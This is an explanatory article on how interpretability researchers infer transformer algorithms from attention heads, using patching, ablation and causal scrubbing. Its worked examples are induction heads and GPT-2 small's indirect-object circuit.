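# How researchers infer a transformer's algorithm from where its attention heads look

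## What an attention pattern shows, and how it reaches the logits

In a transformer language model, attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. For each word, a head computes a set of weights over that word and the words before it, and anyone who can run the model can print these weights. Most numbers inside a neural network have no obvious meaning, but each of these weights corresponds to a word in the prompt, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the field that tries to work out what procedure a trained network carries out) often start with them. For example, they notice that a head at the end of a sentence puts most of its weight on a particular name, and they propose that the model copies that name into its answer.

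Such a proposal is often at least partly right, but a large weight on a word is consistent with several explanations, including some in which the word has no effect on the answer. Researchers argued for years over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude from this dispute that attention patterns are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that testing one requires intervening on the model itself.

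### From tokens to logits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", and the model usually gets such sentences right. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Here every word is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) and adds a second vector for the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. In each layer, the attention heads read the streams and add their outputs to them. Then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately, reads the stream and adds its output. *A Mathematical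 Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier components have added.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

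The model makes a prediction at every position, but only the prediction at the last token, "to", is about what follows the prompt. That prediction is computed entirely from the residual stream at "to", which initially contains only the token and its position. MLPs cannot move information between positions, so if the model answers "Mary", an attention head or chain of heads must have brought the necessary information there. A causal mask lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Models with this restriction are called decoder transformers.

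An attention head reads from source positions and writes to a destination position. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

For a destination position $i$ and a source position $j$, the head first computes an attention score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two residual streams, after the normalisation that every layer applies to its input. $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $d$ is the size of the head's internal vectors, often 64 or 128. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either stream when the other is held fixed. Most textbooks describe the same score as the dot product of a query vector, computed from the destination, and a key vector, computed from the source.

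A softmax over the source positions then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The attention weights for each destination position sum to 1. A head's weights on a prompt form its attention pattern, a triangular table with a row for each destination. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the weight on that token is large.

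Because of the softmax, an attention weight depends on how a token's score compares with the others in its row. If "Mary" gets 0.6 and "John" gets 0.2, their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and adding 100 to every score in the row would leave the weights unchanged. The weight on "Mary" can fall because another token's score rose, even if the score for "Mary" stayed the same. Since the row has to sum to 1, the weight must go somewhere even when no token matches, commonly to the first token, which is then called an attention sink.

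What the head adds to the residual stream at the destination is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

$W_{OV}$ is a second learned matrix, which turns the vector at a source position into the vector the head will write if it attends there. Elhage and colleagues' central observation about heads is that choosing where to attend and computing what to write are separable operations. The weights that determine where a head attends form its QK circuit, and those that determine what it writes form its OV circuit. As a thought experiment, they suggest running the model once to store all the attention patterns, then running it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a model without MLPs, and leaving normalisation aside, the second run is a purely linear function of the tokens, so the only nonlinear step in the original run is computing the patterns.

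An attention pattern therefore shows exactly how much a head attends to each position, but nothing about what the head writes. Two heads with identical patterns can write entirely different vectors.

### One head's share of a logit difference

To measure how a head affects the answer, researchers usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the difference doesn't measure, for example, whether the next word should be a name at all.

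Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give another reason to prefer logit difference to probability, which is that components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may move the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute.

The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so the logit difference would split into one term per component if not for the last normalisation. That step divides the stream by a measure of its size, which depends on all the components together. Researchers usually hold the divisor at the value it took in the actual run, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. The amount that one component's output then adds directly to the logit difference is its direct logit attribution. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that works through the Mary and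 John task using TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting GPT-style models, applies this method to the final stream. It gets an average logit difference of 3.552, exactly matching the model's output on the same eight prompts.

For a head the split goes one step further, because its output is already a sum over source positions. Writing $n$ for the last position, $u$ for an unembedding vector and $\sigma$ for the fixed divisor, the head's direct contribution is

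$$\sum_{j \le n} A_{nj} \cdot \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})^\top\, W_{OV}\, x_j}{\sigma}$$

Each term is the attention weight on a source position times how far the OV output at that position points towards "Mary" and away from "John". *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses the same decomposition, called direct logit attribution by source token, to study how models recall facts.

Two hypothetical heads show how much a head's output matters, in addition to where it attends. One copies names, raising the logit of whichever name it attends to by 5 for each unit of attention. The other puts nearly all its attention on "store", and its output favours neither name.

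| Head | Source position | Attention weight | Push towards "Mary" over "John", per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | "Mary" | 0.6 | +5 | +3.0 |
| Copying head | first "John" | 0.2 | −5 | −1.0 |
| Copying head | all others | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other head | "store" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Other head | all others | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The copying head adds 2.0 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 7.4. The other head adds nothing to the difference, although its attention weight of 0.9 would be the brightest square in a picture of the two patterns. It may well affect the logits in other ways. For example, it might raise the logits of words for things one buys in a shop, or raise both names' logits by 4, but neither effect would change the difference between the two names.

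Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate the same problem with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives the tower an attention weight of 0.30 but adds about 0 to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3. They then tested whether the distinction matters in practice, using a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks questions that depend on its meaning and not just its words. In Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, they disabled the 50 heads whose attention to the relevant sentence added most to the answer's logits. The model's score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0.000. When they instead disabled 50 heads chosen by an older criterion, attention to a token that the model then repeats, the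 score fell to 0.292.

Attention weights can still help find heads. Gema and colleagues replaced the logit contribution in their formula with the attention weight alone, and disabling the top 50 heads in this ranking brought Qwen3-8B down to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the heads ranked by attention did more damage than disabling those ranked by logit contribution. However, attention weights are not reliable from model to model.

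### Three claims inside one hypothesis

Suppose a researcher sees the weight of 0.6 and concludes that the head copies "Mary" into the answer. That conclusion contains three claims: the head reads from the position of "Mary", the information it moves is the name, and the model's output depends on the head moving it. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

An attention pattern shows exactly which positions a head reads from, but not what information it reads there. After the first layer, the residual stream at a position may hold information that earlier heads have brought from other tokens, so a head that attends to the position of "Mary" may not be using the word "Mary". TransformerLens' notebook gives the example of a full stop, which may hold a summary of the sentence it ends. A head that attends to the full stop may be reading that summary, not the identity of the punctuation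 mark. In some models, the useful information about a word is stored at the position next to it.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives a small example in which the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word, "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its actual contribution is 5 plus 1, or 6 logits. No single square of the attention pattern corresponds to that total.

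Researchers test claims about what a head carries by analyzing its OV circuit and using direct logit attribution. To test whether a head copies names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, early in the model, and passed it through the head's OV matrix and then the unembedding, as though the head had attended only to that name. If the same name is among the five highest logits, consistently across many names, the head copies names. This is a better test than a correlation on the original prompts because it doesn't depend on where the head attended in them. But it can miss other kinds of content, such as information that a head writes for later heads to use, which may not resemble any word when passed through the unembedding.

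The remaining question is whether the model depends on the head, and direct logit attribution can mislead in both directions. A head may contribute strongly to the right answer's logit even though the model doesn't depend on it. Gema and colleagues disabled heads that contributed strongly to the correct answer's logit but drew on irrelevant parts of the text, and the score changed little, no more than when they disabled heads at random. A head with a direct contribution of zero may still be indispensable, because later components use its output. To find out whether the model depends on a head, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect on the output.

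### Activation patching

The most informative change is usually a swap between two runs. Researchers write paired prompts that differ in one detail that matters for the task. The obvious partner for the Mary and John sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". Researchers call the original the clean prompt and its partner the corrupted prompt, though the partner's wording is not faulty.

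In activation patching, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation, such as a head's output at the last token, with its saved value from the clean run. The rest of the run continues as normal, and they measure the logit difference. Repeating this for every head, or for every layer and position, maps which activations carry the difference between the two prompts.

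On the eight prompts in TransformerLens' notebook, the logit difference averages 3.55 for the clean prompts and −3.55 for the corrupted ones, which are symmetric because the corrupted prompts are the same eight in a different order. The notebook rescales the outcome so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the invented copying head were in this model, its weights on the corrupted prompt might be reversed, with 0.6 on "John" and 0.2 on "Mary", for a contribution of −2.0. Patching in its clean output would replace −2.0 with +2.0 and raise the logit difference from −3.55 to 0.45, a score of 0.56, provided that no later component changes its output in response.

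A finer patch separates the head's two circuits by copying over only the attention pattern or only the value vectors, which are what the head reads from each source position before the pattern mixes them. The two prompts are identical up to the second clause, so because of the causal mask, the residual streams at the first "Mary" and the first "John" must be identical too. For the copying head, patching the values at those positions therefore does nothing. Patching the pattern recovers the entire effect, because the change in prompt changed where the head attends.

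The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. If the behaviour requires two heads at once, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, while corrupting either breaks the behaviour. If each head is enough without the other, restoring one works and corrupting one has no effect. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a head is idle. A successful restoration can also mislead. A late component's clean activations were computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring them may bring back the right answer even if the important computation happened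 much earlier.

Then there is the choice of partner. Patching can find only components that respond to whatever differs between the prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda go through several variants of the Mary and John sentence to make the point. Adapted to the word order used here, they look like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt (clean: Mary, John … John) | What the patch traces |
|---|---|
| Mary, John … Mary | which name is the answer, and where it stands |
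| John, Mary … Mary | which name is the answer, with its place unchanged |
| Alice, John … John | where the model represents the name itself |
| Mary, John … Alice | whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | everything the task needs |

None of these would reveal how the model knows that a person's name should come next, because all of them call for one.

The logit difference can be misleading in patching experiments. On the corrupted prompt, the model assigns a high probability to "John", so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the logit of "John" and look like a partial recovery of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

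### Composition and path patching

Patching a head's output changes the input to every later component, so the result doesn't show whether the head writes the answer itself or influences another head. Elhage and colleagues call this influence composition, in which a later head uses an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Through the queries or keys, the earlier head changes where the later one attends. Through the values, it changes what information the later head moves from the positions it attends to, and the pair then behaves much like a single head that can move information over a longer distance.

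The invented heads illustrate how large the hidden effect can be. If the head that attends to "store" were in an earlier layer, its output at "to" could enter the copying head's query and change where that head attends. In this example, the copying head would put 0.4 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.4 on "John" without that output, and contribute 0. With it, the copying head would put 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", and contribute 2.0. Direct logit attribution would assign all of the 2.0 to the copying head and none to the earlier head, even though removing the earlier head would eliminate the whole contribution.

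Path patching handles this case. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique under that name, choose a sending head and a receiver, which can be the logits or one input of one head, such as its query. They run the model on the original prompt and replace the sender's output with its output on another prompt, but only along the direct routes to the receiver. These routes can pass through the residual stream and MLPs but not through other heads. Everything after the receiver then recomputes. In the example, patching the path from the earlier head to the logits would not change the logit difference, but patching the path from the earlier head to the copying head's query would lower it by 2.0. Researchers can work backwards from the logits to the heads that affect them directly, then to the heads that influence those, and so learn how the heads are connected as well as which ones matter.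 *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formalizes this by treating the model as a graph, where ordinary patching replaces the value at a vertex and the finer kind replaces it on one edge.

### Ablation

Researchers can use ablation, which removes a head's contribution, when a prompt has no natural partner or when they only want to know whether the model can do without the head. The difficulty is choosing what output should count as no contribution.

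Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which is easy but somewhat crude because zero is an arbitrary value. A head may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, and later components may rely on that vector as a constant. Removing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average across the prompts. This removes the variation between prompts while preserving what they have in common.

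The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters. If every prompt repeats a name, as "John" repeats here, the information that some name occurs twice is the same in all of them, so averaging preserves it. To remove it, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same grammatical form with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another, randomly drawn prompt, and repeats the test over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this method inserts real activations and averages their effects, while mean ablation inserts an average activation and measures a single effect. An average of many activations may be a vector that the model never produces on actual text. If a partner prompt is used instead of a random one, resample ablation is the same as noising.

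These choices can change what researchers conclude about a head, yet published work often leaves them implicit, which *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) criticises. The paper also describes a more troubling result by Makelov and colleagues, who found that patching only some directions within an activation could change the model's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Even a successful patch might therefore not identify the pathway the model ordinarily uses.

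Ablation also tends to understate what a head does. In some models, other heads compensate when one is removed, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing the hypothetical copying head would lower the logit difference by only 0.6, although the head contributes 2.0 in the intact model.

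## Repeated text: the induction head

The opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* mentions the Dursleys several times, and the tokenizer of one small transformer splits their name into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the model reaches a later "urs", some of its heads put most of their attention on the earlier "ley". These heads do the same in any sequence of the form A B … A, attending from the second A to B, the token that followed the first A. If the current token has not occurred before, they attend mostly to the attention sink at the start of the text.

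Elhage and colleagues found these heads in 2021 in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and named them induction heads. The pattern suggests an algorithm: find where the current token last appeared, see which token followed it, and predict that token. This works whatever the tokens are, so a model could use it to repeat a name that never appeared in its training data.

### Why it takes two heads

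One head cannot carry out this algorithm alone, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention score depends only on the streams at the two positions, and in the first layer the stream at "ley" contains no information about the "urs" before it. A first-layer head could attend from one "urs" to another, because the two streams hold the same token, but it would then copy "urs". To attend to "ley", a head needs an earlier layer's head to have already written "the previous token was urs" into the stream at that position. A head that consistently attends one position back can write this information, and is called a previous-token head.

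The score formula shows how the two heads fit together. Write $e(t)$ for the starting vector of token $t$, and $M$ for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving out normalisation and all other heads, the stream at source position $j$ is now $e(t_j) + M e(t_{j-1})$. If the query comes from the current token alone, the induction head's score is proportional to

$$e(t_i)^\top W_{QK}\, e(t_j) \;+\; e(t_i)^\top W_{QK} M\, e(t_{j-1})$$

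The left-hand term compares the current token with the source token, which doesn't help with induction. The right-hand term uses composition through the keys to compare the current token with the token before the source. If the matrix $W_{QK}M$ gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head will attend to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token.

Take the text "Mr Dursley and Mrs Durs", with a marker at the start. In layer 0, the previous-token head copies each token's identity one position forward. In layer 1, the induction head at the last position sends out a query for "urs". Suppose that a match scores 6, the start marker always scores 3, and everything else scores 0:

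| Position | Token | Previous token, as copied in layer 0 | Score from position 8 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | 3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | Mr | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | D | Mr | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | urs | D | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | ley | urs | 6 | 0.937 |
| 5 | and | ley | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | Mrs | and | 0 | 0.002 |
| 7 | D | Mrs | 0 | 0.002 |
| 8 | urs | D | 0 | 0.002 |

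The head's OV circuit then reads the token at position 4, "ley", and raises its logit. The copied "urs" at that position makes the head attend there, while "ley" determines what the head writes. If the first name had been "Smith", nothing would match, and the start marker would get about 0.7 of the attention.

The induction head's attention pattern shows a strong link between "urs" and "ley" but doesn't show the previous-token head that made it possible. It also doesn't determine which mechanism is at work, because a different one could produce an identical pattern. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, where an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and brings back that copy's position. The induction head shifts this position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. This requires positional information in the residual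 stream, which their own models lack.

### Scores on random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of the hypothesis, because a head that attends to any earlier token that could plausibly come next would often attend to "ley" after "urs", even if it did not detect repetition. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by two properties that a head must show on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition helps predict the next token.

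Prefix matching concerns where the head attends. To measure it, Olsson and colleagues generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and average the weight the head gives to the tokens induction would predict next. Copying concerns what the head outputs. To measure it, they pass the output through the unembedding, keep only the logits it raises above the average, and calculate the share of the increase that goes to the token the head attends to. They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. Real heads fall along a continuum on both scores, but some score far above chance.

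These scores show what a head does, but not how it does it. Elhage and colleagues had examined the weights of their two-layer model and found that the induction heads' keys drew on the output of a layer-0 head that attends mainly to the previous token. (A software bug had distorted their chart of these interactions, and they later published a correction.) They then multiplied out the matrices to get two tables, each with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. One describes how strongly the head matches the current token with the token before the one it might attend to, and the other describes how much attending to a token raises each logit. If the hypothesis is right, both tables should have higher values where a token is paired with itself.

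Elhage and colleagues summarised this with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of such a table is a combination of tokens that the table only rescales, and a positive eigenvalue means that the table maps the combination to more of the same. The induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The selection of these heads did not guarantee this result. The researchers had picked them partly for their strong interaction with the previous-token head, but a strong interaction could also have had negative eigenvalues, and nothing in the selection required the heads to copy. Elhage and colleagues were less sure that eigenvalues are the best way to summarise such a matrix.

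In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the heads' attention scores in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token). Making the previous-token head attend to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the effect of the head's attention unexplained.

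### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* presents a more systematic way to measure how much a hypothesis misses. Researchers draw the model's computation as one graph and their explanation as a second, simpler graph, then state which parts correspond. Any such explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a component is supposed to compute whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, its activation on the input 5, 6, 7 should work as well as its activation on 8, 0, 4, because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. If the other two numbers play no role in the explanation, random values should work equally well in their place.

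The algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards to the inputs. Wherever it needs an activation, it picks one at random from those the hypothesis allows. It makes all these replacements in the same run. If the hypothesis is accurate, the model should perform about as well as before. If the hypothesis leaves out an important route, the algorithm will fill that route with information from unrelated text, and performance will drop.

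Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the particular input, not that the model could work without it. A good result doesn't prove the hypothesis. The method checks whether the model's activations group inputs as described in the hypothesis, and Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses would pass.

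### What the simple account of induction recovers

The researchers applied the method to a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. From the attention patterns, they identified heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous-token head. They tested the model on passages of web text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help, without checking whether it helped in each passage. The model's average loss was 0.160. When the induction heads received a different, random text while the rest of the model ran normally, the loss rose to 0.213. A hypothesis is scored by how much of this 0.053 difference it explains, from 0% if it does no better than the random text to 100% if it matches the original model.

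The simple account claims that the induction heads' queries come only from the current token, their keys only from what the previous-token head copied, and their values only from the source token. The researchers tested each claim alone and then all three together. Testing the claim about values alone recovered 90%, while testing the claim about queries alone recovered only 51%. Testing all three together recovered only 35%.

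| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the other layer-0 heads, with average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also using the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also using the real attention of four layer-0 heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replacing that real attention with a simple rule for three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

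The largest single improvement came from including the other layer-0 heads, with attention patterns taken from unrelated text so that only their typical behaviour could help. Many of these heads attend partly to their own position, and so add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream in much the same way every time. The induction heads apparently use this copy along with the original.

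Longer matches also helped. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name, which is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone. The researchers let queries and keys draw on the current token and the two before it, the shortest window that captured nearly all of the benefit.

The rest involved heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their average attention represents this poorly because the copies are in different places in each text. Restoring the real attention patterns of these heads and the previous-token head brought the total to 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific because it no longer constrained these patterns. The researchers then observed that a layer-0 head reads the same vector from any copy of a token, so attending to all the copies has the same effect as attending to the current token alone. Using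 this rule for the queries and returning to average attention for the keys recovered 86% with a more specific hypothesis.

In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the three separate ones (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36). This makes 35% look less like a refutation of the two-head account. The account is approximately right about each input, but combining the three approximations loses most of the effect.

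### A head that also parrots

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, studied a model of the same design, with the same three heads in the same roles. Their version of path patching is a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Researchers list the paths from input to output that matter, and every other path receives activations from a random text. The team used ordinary web text without selecting passages where induction helps. They measured the absolute change in loss at each token because improvements on some tokens could otherwise offset worse results on others, making an altered model appear to match the original.

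On this stricter measure, the simple account explained 28.2%. Letting the other layer-0 heads contribute raised this to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%. To find what was still unexplained, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at tokens where the patched model did worse than the original. Many were words, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the passage, even where no repeated phrase preceded them.

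They proposed that head 1.5 performs both induction and "parroting", in which it attends to earlier tokens in proportion to how likely such tokens are to recur in general, whatever the current token is, and raises their logits. For example, a surname in a news article is likely to come up again. To test this, they separated passages where induction helps from passages where copying any earlier token helps. The three-token account left about 24% of the effect unexplained in the first group and 54% in the second. Adding the paths that parroting would need, which let the source token itself affect where head 1.5 attends, raised the share explained on ordinary text to 73.5%.

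So the name "induction head" describes only part of what head 1.5 does. The remaining 26.5% might involve further behaviours, and even a high score wouldn't guarantee that the list of paths was complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where a hypothesis that includes just over half of the voters predicts every result even though it leaves out the rest.

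### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized, with "preliminary and indirect evidence", that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

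Heads that copy exactly could account for so much only if they also matched approximately, finding something like A and predicting something like B. Olsson and colleagues found examples in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended from a word in a sentence to the corresponding next word in an earlier translation of that sentence. Another sorted invented phrases by type, so that after "January bird" it attended mainly to the label of "April fish" rather than that of "grey bird". On problems of this kind, it put about 65% of its attention in the right places. Both heads had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens, 0.85 and 0.94. The translation head's copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers have to process its output.

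The main evidence came from training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. (Nats are the units of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed the jump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which makes a previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

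They also ablated individual heads and found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning in small models without MLPs. For their large models, they had no ablations and rated the evidence as "medium" and correlational. They noted that other heads that depend on composition might form in the same period, and that in a large model these could together contribute more than the induction heads.

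### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and the model solves a new one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, a rival explanation of this ability. Function-vector heads, which other researchers had described in 2023 and 2024, write a vector that represents the whole task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any useful examples in the prompt.

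To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt average a head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer. They rank all heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, by this score and by an induction score much like prefix matching.

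In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors had no heads in common. In the others, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Ablating the strongest induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

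When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks fell further than when they ablated random heads, as earlier studies had found. But when they ablated induction heads and spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than 1 billion parameters fell no further than it did with random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between their effects grew with model size.

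The ranking was different on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 paper had distinguished its measure from few-shot learning, so the new result doesn't contradict its experiments on small models. But the result undermines the common reading that induction heads let large models learn a task from examples. The extrapolation from small models to large ones also looks weaker, because the advantage of induction heads shrinks with scale even on the 2022 measure.

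Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning during training. In the seven models whose training history Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, although this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs at once, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is divided. In that case, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet ablating them did substantial damage. A more direct test of the stepping-stone idea would be to remove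 induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

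## Choosing between two names: from the last token back to the mechanism

Induction alone can't complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The word "to" has occurred once before, in "went to the store", so an induction head at the end of the sentence would predict "the". The natural answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. To explain how GPT-2 small finds this name, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. At each step, they used the attention patterns of the heads they had just found to guess what those heads did.

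### The task and its reference prompts

The task is called indirect object identification. The first clause introduces two people. In the second clause, one of them (the subject) gives something to the other (the indirect object), and the model has to predict the indirect object's name. The four labeled positions are IO ("Mary"), S1 (the first "John"), S2 (the second "John"), and END (the final "to", where the model makes its prediction).

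Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 templates with common places, objects, and names from a list of 100 English first names. Every inserted word is a single token. Each template has two versions, one with the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John") and one with it second ("John and Mary … John"), so a model can't succeed by always choosing the first name or always choosing the more recent one.

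Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. It gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the indirect object was only 49%, because other continuations are possible. On a similar sentence in TransformerLens' notebook, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70%, and "the", "John" and "them" between 4% and 5% each.

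For path patching, the researchers took the replacement outputs from the same three-name sentences they used for mean ablation, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

The TransformerLens notebook describes two ways a transformer might solve the task. It could bring both names to END and then use an MLP to delete the repeated one. Or it could have a head that attends to earlier names but avoids the repeated one, and copies whatever name it attends to. MLPs should directly contribute much of the logit difference in the first case, and attention heads in the second.

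### Three heads that copy a name

Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head at END to the logits, using the three-name prompts. On those prompts, a head that copies names would write "Alice" or "Bob", which should have little effect on the difference between "Mary" and "John". The drop in logit difference is therefore roughly the head's direct contribution.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Direct logit attribution in TransformerLens' notebook gives much the same result on its eight prompts, where head 9.9 alone contributes 2.99 to the total of 3.55. The MLPs contribute almost nothing directly, which favours the second proposal.

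Path patching had shown that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 help the model choose the right name, but not how. The three heads attend from END to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59. Based on this pattern, Wang and colleagues proposed that the heads copy the name they attend to, and called them name mover heads.

A weight of 0.59 on "Mary" doesn't establish copying, so the researchers ran two tests. In the first, they took 500 prompts and compared a head's attention to each name with how far its output pointed along that name's unembedding vector. For the subject, they added the attention to S1 and S2. The correlation was above 0.81, so the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction.

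The second test was the copy score, which measures how often a name comes out among the five highest logits after passing through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored less than 20%.

The correlation uses the residual streams that the heads actually read in layers 9 and 10, but it also depends on the attention the heads had on these prompts. The copy score doesn't depend on attention, but it uses the stream just after the first MLP, many layers before a name mover reads it. Either result alone would leave some doubt about copying, but together they make it hard to think of another explanation for what these heads write.

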